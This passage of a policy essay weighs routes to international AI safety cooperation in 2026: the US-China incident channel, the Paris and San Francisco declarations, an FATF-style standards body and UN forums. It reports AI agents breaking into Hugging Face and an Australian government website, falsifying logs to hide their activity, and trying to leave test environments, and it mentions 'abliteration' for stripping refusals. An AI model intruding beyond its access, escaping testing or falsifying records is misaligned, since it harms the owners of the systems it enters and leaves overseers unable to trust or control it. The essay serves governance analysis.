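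Even a well-run channel cannot make the other government believe a message. Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents broke into the Chinese port's systems and falsified the logs, Washington would be asking Beijing to accept that the intrusion was an accident when the logs suggested otherwise.

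Christopher LaRoche raised a similar problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A record of honest reports about smaller incidents would help, which seems a good reason to set the threshold for reporting fairly low at first.

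### The objection from rivalry

Critics can argue, with plenty of evidence, that the two governments see each other as the main danger. The day after the White House announced the channel, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Bessent, in the same interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

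Officials with these views will be reluctant to report their own failures. An honest account of how an agent escaped also shows a rival how the developer's safeguards work and where they are weak. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

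Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but only if the exchange is mutual. In remarks that AI Safety China summarized, Cai said China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. This makes a common definition harder to reach, because neither government will want to adopt the other's draft.

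Still, rivalry is a weaker objection to an emergency line than to Chan's other proposals, because suspicious governments are more likely than friendly ones to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua centre that helps run the unofficial talks, warns of this mistake. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work where interests overlap, including common terminology, exercises based on imagined crises and a way to communicate about incidents.

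Rivalry does more damage to the exchange of information about threat actors, because some hackers work for the governments that would exchange it, or operate with their tolerance. Rivalry may also limit the common guidelines, but those can start with the few requests that neither government wants any model to answer.

### Speed, and the countries left out

Supporters can also argue that two governments settle narrow questions faster than a large body. The record partly supports this. Washington and Beijing announced the channel five days after Bessent described the American proposal, and the Lima statement came six months after the first talks. By contrast, dozens of states voted against Russia's AI resolution in a UN committee, and although the resolution passed, it set no procedure for emergencies.

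But these quick agreements are a sentence or two each, and the two governments have been slow to turn them into working arrangements. More than two years passed between their first and second rounds of formal AI talks. However, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the Board of Trade, a joint body that came out of the same series of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. So the two governments can get a new institution running when they want to, although cutting tariffs on farm goods is easier than deciding what to reveal about a failed AI test.

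Progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. But an emergency line has to work when the leaders are on bad terms, or when someone else is in charge. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the current stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That is a sensible aim, but it requires named officials who keep their jobs and keep talking through the next dispute.

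The more serious weakness is that the agreement leaves out other countries, and neither government's text includes a promise to warn them. The best-known incidents of 2026 did not involve China. If the channel had existed when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and Washington had used it, Beijing would have learned of the intrusion, possibly without Australia knowing.

Several Chinese sources have made this point. Cai says AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers, and Zheng calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. China's foreign ministry describes the dialogue as an "important pathway" to governance of AI for everyone, with the UN in a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing has diplomatic reasons to say this, because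 it presents itself as the champion of countries that feel excluded, but it has not yet publicly proposed that other countries receive the warnings.

A bilateral agreement could spread in stages. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests taking the understanding on human control of nuclear decisions to Britain, France and Russia first, and then to the UN. That approach suits a general principle, which other states can endorse at any time. It suits warnings less well, because a country whose hospitals are under attack needs to know immediately. Washington and Beijing could agree between themselves that whichever of them learns of a serious incident will also alert the country where it is happening.

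## The case for small groups of willing states

The September agreement between the United States and China does not entitle third countries to a warning, but other governments can agree to warn each other. In November 2026, two groups of states signed declarations on AI within a week of each other, one in Paris about the safety of AI models and one in San Francisco about the supply chains behind them. Neither group needed every state, or both leading AI powers, to agree.

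### Why keep the group small

A small group of states can share dangerous findings with less risk of a leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is just under 10% in a group of ten and about 85% in a group of 190. The numbers are invented, but the difference helps explain why a government might tell nine others about a flaw in its power grid but not a meeting of 190. A small group can also choose members with a good record of keeping secrets. Britain's quick support for the American view of the encryption threat probably owed a good deal to the intelligence the two countries already share.

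A small group can also start without the governments that would block it. At the UN in September, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and 16 other countries urged member states to "explore creating an international institution" for AI that could set standards and enable verification (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Trump rejected global control of AI the same day. Canada, Finland and Norway, which had all signed the UN statement, joined the Paris declaration seven weeks later without needing American consent. The bilateral route has not been obviously faster. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel between Washington and Beijing was still not operating in mid-November.

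Supporters also think that "middle powers", countries with economic weight but no leading AI industry, have more leverage together than they use. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would open their markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. An American company would then have to meet the rule to sell in Japan or Germany, even if the US government opposed it. But these countries need the products. An opinion article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. If a company refused the terms, both it and its customers would suffer.

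Middle powers may be better suited to drafting standards than to making threats. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concedes that they cannot enforce limits on the leading powers, but argues that they can write standards that rivals would not propose to each other. This could help with the problem Cai Cuihong raised about the US-China talks, where neither government wants to adopt the other's definitions. A definition of an AI incident written by Canada or Japan would at least not come from the United States or China.

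Small groups can grow. Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative behind the San Francisco text, began in December 2025 with the United States and five partners. By the following summer it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Several such groups can also coexist. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted this, arguing that AI's problems are too varied, and its politics too difficult, for any one global body to handle.

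### What the Paris signatories promised

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Élysée published the meeting's declaration that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*), but some of its verbs express much stronger commitments than others.

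| Subject | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognize or explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The repository's contents, which "could" include test methods and results |
| Accountability | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut models down | Governments "recognize the need" for clear laws on large-scale damage; developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards |
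| Early warning | Share information and build warning systems, in general terms; governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | A common classification of incidents, timely sharing about serious ones, and a possible cooperation mechanism |

The evaluation commitment is the most promising. According to The Korea Times article, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they share no benchmark. One company may call a model "high risk" when another would release it routinely, and an official who reads both companies' reports cannot tell. A standard format would help officials compare them. The repository might hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The signatories are also meant to build on an existing international network of government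 testing bodies. But each signatory apparently decides which of its own findings are too sensitive to publish, and those are likely to include the most worrying results.

The commitments in the accountability section have large exceptions. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. Under that last condition, OpenAI could turn away a French government tester without breaking its commitment if the American framework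 for frontier models turns out to stop companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

The promise on shutdown is stronger than it looks because it covers models during training and internal use. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that began only at public release would have missed them. But developers promise to shut down only what is within their control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The text acknowledges the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but contains no commitment to address it. The two models that Tech Against Terrorism found most compliant show how serious that gap is.

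Governments promise less than the companies do. In the declaration, policymakers only recognize the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which follows the Élysée's summary, describes this as a commitment. Some governments also have money at stake. Canada had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News, so it would be holding to account a company it is funding.

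The declaration is weakest on early warning, which matters most for a shared understanding of risk. It opens with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the sentence that might have put this into practice only recognizes the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration does not oblige any state to contact another and, like the US-China agreement, lacks a threshold, a named office, a deadline and a duty to answer.

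The Paris text goes further than the US-China texts in describing what a warning should be about. It mentions cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last would cover a near miss, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. The whistleblower channels are also a firm commitment, and they could be useful sooner than the rest. An employee who sees a company hide an incident would have someone in government to tell, even in a country that does not require the company to report it.

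### Who signed, and who did not

The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reported a different list from the Canadian prime minister's office. That list had six states, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as ten companies (the same nine plus Sakana AI) and four civil society groups. The Canadian office said that the declaration was open to new signatories and that it would keep the list up to date. Late signatures probably explain the three extra states on the Dutch list, but not why Sakana AI is missing from it.

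Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* casts doubt on how effective the commitments can be without wider support, especially from the two leading countries. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the meeting but did not sign for the United States.

The US government's absence matters less than it would in an ordinary agreement between states, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed for themselves. AI companies hold most evaluation results and are often the first to know of an incident, so nine governments with modest influence in AI could gain access to information that few of them could produce. Google's absence is harder to make up for. A group that includes companies also faces the problem of who writes the rules. In September Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez,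 objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar", as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported. Cohere now takes part, unlike hundreds of smaller developers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French research centre on AI safety, criticised the Paris declaration as too weak. The text sets no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every developer would have to stop. CeSIA was equally critical of the declaration from the New Delhi AI summit in February, which it covered under the title *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

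No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA in public. The French presidency had presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, which is generous, since the text itself credits the Frontier Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit. A better reply would be that the lack of enforcement matters more for some promises than for others. A company that shuts down a profitable model loses money while its rivals carry on, so it needs a rule that binds them too, whereas a government that puts test results into a common repository gets everyone else's results in return. The repository might therefore work voluntarily, but CeSIA is right that shared limits probably would not.

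The declaration has no timetable either. Britain could supply one in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States. Prime Minister Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of the group's discussions.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States signed a declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It seeks to protect sensitive technology (goods, software, materials and knowledge) and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The members want to stop hostile actors from acquiring the technology or using it for economic pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. They also call for coordinated action against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions,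 and non-market policies and practices", which fits Washington's usual complaints about China, though the phrase does not name it.

The Paris signatories worry about what an AI model might do, or help somebody do, even when a friendly company made it. The San Francisco members were concerned with outsiders who might steal the technology or cut off the supply of parts. A Paris member would therefore want to know that a certain model gives useful answers about nerve agents, while a San Francisco member would want to know which trading company is smuggling chips or which mine has stopped shipping gallium. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience. The members did not come together to discuss dangerous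 models, though the security and resilience group might one day do so.

The two aims can conflict, and Britain and Japan signed both texts. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help the Paris group develop its common framework, but it might also count as sensitive "knowledge" that the San Francisco group's members want to keep from rivals. British officials would then have to decide which commitment took priority.

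This problem will grow as the memberships overlap further. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text soon afterwards. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reported that Finland and Norway had joined Pax Silica by June. Canada, which played a leading role in Paris, is not a member. Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits, though he rates it highly as a forum.

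Pax Silica can offer its members a better chance of getting chips, which the Paris group cannot, and this probably explains much of its growth. But Washington may ask for loyalty in return. Logos Press' *Geopolitical rivalry is slowing global AI regulation* cites a Reuters report that the State Department was drafting a letter to ask its partners to choose a side in the AI race. A country that received such a letter would find it harder to invite Chinese experts to discuss incident warnings.

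An editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, was more hopeful. It treated the Paris and San Francisco declarations as parts of the same effort, which the whole international community would eventually turn into coherent rules. That is possible for the Paris declaration, but it is hard to see how China could ever join the San Francisco one, which exists largely to reduce dependence on China.

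### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Neither declaration penalises states that break their promises. Trager (2026), who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to do so in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. Trager wants a new international body to set standards for AI safety, modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. An article in *Fortune* (2026) had recommended the same model in May. It argued that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, much as banks move money.

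The G7 group of rich democracies created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so there was no treaty to ratify. The FATF sets standards that its members write into their own laws. Its reviewers check whether each country's laws and regulators are stopping money laundering, but it does not send experts into banks. Countries that fail go on a "grey list" or the more serious "black list", and members must make their banks look more closely at any transaction involving a blacklisted country.

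Most of the pressure to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes from banks. If a bank in Frankfurt receives a transfer from a blacklisted country, checking it properly takes staff and time, and the fee is small. A mistake could bring fines in the billions and lose the bank the partner banks it needs to handle dollars, so the cheapest option is to refuse all business from that country. Greylisted countries face higher costs and lose investment, while blacklisted ones are largely cut off from the global financial system. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

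Trager's AI body would begin in the same way, with a statement from a summit or a meeting of ministers. Its members would adopt common standards, which might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety tests, and allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify countries whose laws met the standards and name those whose laws did not. Members could then refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or their best models. The plan would also reward countries that complied. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called for a global "technology stability" body in September, and Trager's plan describes how such a body could work.

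### Which steps carry over to AI

The founding would be easy to copy. Macron got nine governments and nine companies to sign a text in one meeting, and Trager thinks governments could build the new body within months.

Agreeing on standards would be harder, because money laundering is a fairly stable offence, while the abilities of AI models change every few months. Trager points out that the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a body of this kind can move quickly. But everyone had seen those attacks, whereas governments may disagree about whether anything has happened after a strange result in a laboratory test. The common evaluation framework promised in Paris, if it appears, would give such a body a starting point.

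The practice of reviewing national laws carries over to AI only in part. Trager argues, correctly, that reviewers could learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading its laws and executive orders, without sending inspectors to California. But they could not learn from Executive Order 14409 what score makes a model "covered", because the tests are classified. A good law can also go unused. To check what happens in practice, Trager would use data from companies that supply computing power, and agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Both would need the cooperation of companies that are mostly American, and probably the tolerance of the US government.

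The list is simple to publish, but the balance of power behind it would differ from the FATF's. American leaders backed the FATF from the start, and it could threaten other countries with the loss of access to dollars, which they badly needed. In AI, the two countries whose laws matter most are also the main suppliers. A group that blacklisted the United States would give up the best models for its own hospitals and laboratories.

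Trager answers that the leading powers also depend on others. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany makes precision optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials for chipmaking. These countries have real leverage, but Japan and South Korea have just agreed with Washington to act together against supply chain disruptions, and the Netherlands and Germany were expected to do the same. It is hard to imagine them cutting off American chipmakers a year later because Congress had not passed a law on AI incidents. Acting against China, or against a small country with no allies in the group, would be much easier, and Beijing would then have good reason to see the list as an American weapon. Trager expects both powers to join eventually, especially if their trading partners do. Trump's speech to the General Assembly makes that doubtful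 for Washington in the near future, although Bessent took part in Macron's meeting.

Market pressure should work reasonably well for chips and cloud computing. A cloud provider could lose customers, contracts and its licence, so like the bank in Frankfurt it might drop a listed country to avoid trouble. The comparison with banks does not hold for open-weight models. An international payment usually has to pass through a bank, which can refuse it, whereas someone who downloads a model from a listed country needs nobody's approval and can share copies on a portable drive.

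### The countries outside

Small groups tend to bring together states that are already good at protecting themselves. If an AI agent from one of the Paris companies got into the network of a hospital in Ghana, which has not signed the declaration, the company might tell the French and British governments. The declaration doesn't require anyone to tell Ghana's government, although it doesn't prevent it either, because the passage on warnings refers simply to sharing "between governments". Ghana may have fewer specialists than Britain who could notice the intrusion without a warning, so the warning would be more useful there.

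Exclusion does less harm with the public repository. A Ghanaian official could use it to compare two models before buying one, without needing any diplomatic relationship. A group that cares about outsiders can therefore publish its methods and general results, and keep only the dangerous details and live investigations for members.

Small groups can also cause resentment by setting rules for states outside them. About 160 of the jurisdictions committed to the FATF's standards are not among its 40 members, and they follow rules that others wrote because refusing would be worse. A similar arrangement for AI could be harsher. A government without the staff to draft an AI law might lose cloud services for its schools and clinics, even if nobody there had ever built a dangerous model.

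Some AI bodies already ask countries to join on terms they did not set. The Global Partnership on AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts, has 46 members and is supposed to be open to others. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, by a former G20 negotiator who presented the OECD's AI principles in 2019, notes that newcomers must endorse those principles even if they had no say in them. The Paris Declaration is open in the same sense, because new signatories accept a finished text. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, argues that a framework for AI would be legitimate only if middle powers and developing economies had a voice in it, and that nobody should present it as a European project or an alliance against China. On this view, Sierra Leone's signature is welcome but does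 not give the rest of Africa a voice.

China's foreign ministry has made the political version of this complaint. Asked about the San Francisco text, its spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. Beijing acted on the complaint in 2026 by announcing a World AI Cooperation Organization of 38 countries, whose stated aim is to help developing countries build and use AI. This weakens the promise to start small and admit others later. The FATF could count on countries joining later because there was only one dollar system and they risked being shut out of it, but a country that dislikes the terms offered in Paris or San Francisco can now join Beijing's organization instead.

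## The case for a response open to all states

Supporters of universal cooperation argue that a dangerous group can work from any country, or through several at once, so a deal among a few governments will always miss part of the danger. They want to work through the United Nations, where Ghana and every other country that did not sign the Paris or San Francisco declarations already have a seat.

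### A plan for a global observatory

Eleonore Pauwels, then a research fellow at the United Nations University, made this argument in 2019 in *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*. Pauwels describes how AI is combining with biotechnology, robotics, cyber tools and 3D printing in ways that governments poorly understand, while the results spread to many states and private groups. As a result, no single government can see a whole threat. Suppose somebody asks an American chatbot about a virus, orders DNA from a German supplier and rents a laboratory in Malaysia. Each government might notice one fairly ordinary event, and none would have much reason to worry until someone put the three together.

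Pauwels thought the UN had few tools for anticipating such threats and proposed a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would bring together governments, companies and other experts to study possible futures with a shared method. They would identify who needed to be involved for each combination of technologies, write scenarios, and use those scenarios to plan prevention.

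For example, researchers had shown by 2019 that malicious software could add false tumours to hospital scans. The observatory might have brought scanner manufacturers, security researchers and health ministries together to work out how such an attack would unfold in rich and poor countries. A ministry with few specialists could then have learned which systems to protect before an attack.

This was a modest plan, because scenarios are general assessments and reveal few secrets. But they are hard to write well. The experts Dwyer and Brough interviewed for the British government struggled to name future convergences, and a larger group could share the same blind spots. The ministry also could not have learned from a scenario what a company had found in a confidential test.

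The UN does not seem to have set up the observatory, and Pauwels has since left the university's policy research centre. The World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2018) had already suggested that big companies and powerful states were a likely obstacle, because they may see little value in multilateral control of technologies they regard as lucrative and as their own.

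Two UN efforts include parts of Pauwels's idea. For its *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), the UN surveyed more than 1,100 people and organizations in 136 countries about shared dangers. IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks* explained that the report puts AI among technological risks and biological threats among societal ones. An AI-designed pathogen would belong in both groups. The UN's scientific panel on AI now assesses the evidence for all member states. Neither effort does quite what Pauwels wanted, which was to have governments and companies work through the same scenarios together.

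### The lesson Zheng draws from nuclear weapons

In a reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng reaches a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against their spread, dealt mostly with states, but Zheng argues that decades of practice turned it into a system that also kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Strict controls on materials and technology made a bomb very hard to build. Export controls, conventions and national duties made each government responsible for the companies and people on its territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists little room to operate.

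AI is not subject to controls like those on dangerous materials. A government can guard enriched uranium, but AI models, computing power and data are spread across civilian businesses, often beyond effective oversight. A model that helps a chemist can also help someone planning a poisoning. Limiting the number of models would not help much either, because a single model can serve any number of users. Counterterrorism officers have traditionally watched materials, money and chains of command, but Zheng points out that a small group using AI may leave little of that evidence to find.

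Zheng overstates the contrast a little by calling AI "neither a high-threshold nor a centralized technology". Training a frontier model takes a huge computing cluster, and Zheng accepts Chan's point that most of these clusters are in the United States and China. But using a model, or copying an open-weight one, has become cheap.

This distinction helps explain why Zheng considers US-China cooperation necessary but insufficient. The two governments could do a great deal about how their companies train and release models, but much less about security arbitrage that relies on a modified copy of a model in a third country.

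Zheng therefore proposes widening cooperation in stages. Washington and Beijing would first resume official talks, which they have since done, and agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that neither will tolerate. They would then promote these red lines in regional and global forums. Zheng's model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which was largely symbolic but showed that rivals can agree that a danger is unacceptable.

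In the last stage, the two governments would take the problem to the UN. They would ask its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to cover misuse by non-state actors, and seek a clear statement of what every state must do to prevent it. They would also connect these efforts to the UN's existing work on terrorism. For example, if Washington and Beijing agreed that no model should help anyone make a virus more contagious, Brazil and Indonesia could commit to holding developers on their territory to the same rule.

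The UN has imposed duties of this kind before. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Zheng does not mention the resolution, but it may be a better model than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it bound all states without requiring each to ratify a treaty. It passed because none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed it.

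### What speakers asked of the Security Council

France convened a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, during its presidency of the Council. Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work, counted three earlier formal meetings on AI, including one that the United States convened in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the September meeting as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

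The table gives the main requests, as reported by Xinhua, Shang and Tan, Stanciuc, and Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; licences for frontier AI; agreements that promote AI made safe by design |
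| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring models' abilities and risks; rapid incident reports; secure channels for news of threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess frontier models and verify promises; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notice of incidents that matter for global security |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister of France | Rules that states write together within the UN; stronger safeguards and oversight; a global governance mechanism |
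| Ed Miliband, foreign secretary of Britain | Openness from AI companies; better protection against AI accidents; a single set of global standards |
| Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight for development and security |

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all wanted governments to hear about serious incidents, even though Bengio was there partly to criticize the other two. He told the Council that AI companies were choosing to race and could slow down. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted to require companies to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that an investigator in Australia could check OpenAI's account of an intrusion herself.

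Some people suspect that such warnings are marketing. Bengio acknowledged this in the meeting but replied that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour he described. The companies may still have mixed motives, since a global standard would also bind their competitors. That is a good reason for governments to write the standard. Altman seemed to accept this when he said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

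The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method. A ban on AI-made biological weapons, which seems the easiest of Amodei's requests to grant, would therefore add something only if it required governments to make developers test for this danger and block it. That requirement would in turn need verification, which Amodei also requests and which is harder to grant.

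Miliband wanted to pursue the single set of standards through the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027, but most UN members do not belong to the G20, so his plan was less universal than it sounded. Barrot came closer to the universal position by asking states to write the rules together within the UN.

The Council's meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The Council has only fifteen members, but its binding decisions apply to every UN member. The United States and Russia can each veto such decisions, and both had just argued for leaving control of AI to national governments.

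The Security Council would find many AI incidents hard to handle even without the veto. New York University's Center on International Cooperation explains in *Aware but Unwired* that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable attackers. Before it can impose sanctions or authorize force, the Council has to determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a threat to peace exists. It is unclear whether that would cover an AI agent escaping from a company's test and shutting down a foreign port. The center considers a new Council body on AI unrealistic while the permanent members disagree. It recommends regular expert briefings and a clearer understanding of when harm involving AI threatens the peace.

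### China's case for the United Nations

Fu Cong told the Council that it was "incumbent upon the international community to work more closely together", The Indian Express reported. China's foreign ministry also wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI. The reasoning links safety to development. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian argues that cooperation between the United States and China should help other countries build their own capacity rather than exclude them from the technology. On this view, if a few rich states write the safety rules, they may protect their own lead along with everyone's security.

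Delangue's story gives this view some support. He told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models were more restricted. A hospital in a country without access to a capable model would have found it harder to defend itself. But an attacker might also want a model with fewer restrictions, so access alone is not a sufficient security policy.

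China also has a lot to gain from the UN. It can present American chip controls there as a way of keeping poorer countries behind, and many governments will sympathize. But China has also worked outside the UN, through its own World AI Cooperation Organization and talks with Washington.

Supporters of the UN also disagree about what AI safety should protect. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares countries' statements at the UN's July meeting on AI. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of mostly developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be based on international human rights law. These differences could make even a list of AI threats hard to agree on, since one government may see a system that tracks protesters as a danger and another may see it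 as a security tool.

### What the Global Dialogue can do

The July meeting was the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. The Dialogue is open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Nations says more than 3,000 people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. They heard the scientific panel's preliminary report and discussed AI's opportunities, the gaps between countries, safety and human rights.

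The Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty or issue orders. The UN describes it as "not a negotiating forum", and each session ends with a summary that two co-chairs write in their own name. The UN says it chose this design so that every country could take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. A two-person delegation can make its case without following a dozen drafting sessions. The drawback is that a government can agree with everything it hears without taking on any new obligation.

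The co-chairs of the Geneva session, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw views converging on AI's promise for development, on the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills, and on human rights, especially the protection of children. They also found growing agreement that nobody can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these points, and none covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or incident warnings.

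Secretary-General Guterres had asked for more, including common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to the co-chair of one discussion in a United Nations transcript. He also announced a child safety pledge and a network to help countries build AI capacity, and pressed for a global AI fund. The UN's online Partnerships Hub listed more than 350 commitments and projects from governments and other groups, all voluntary.

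Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the Dialogue's range of participants. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they criticize the Dialogue because it included little discussion of who was responsible for the harms it covered, and largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. They also regret that the United States was absent. Most of the leading AI developers are based there, so a forum without it can still help other countries compare their views, but participants will struggle to learn what those developers know.

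The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation expects the co-chairs to seek common understandings on which subjects should come first. If they included incident warnings, the Dialogue could begin to fill the gap that the US-China and Paris texts leave.

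### Why poorer states' weakness matters to everyone

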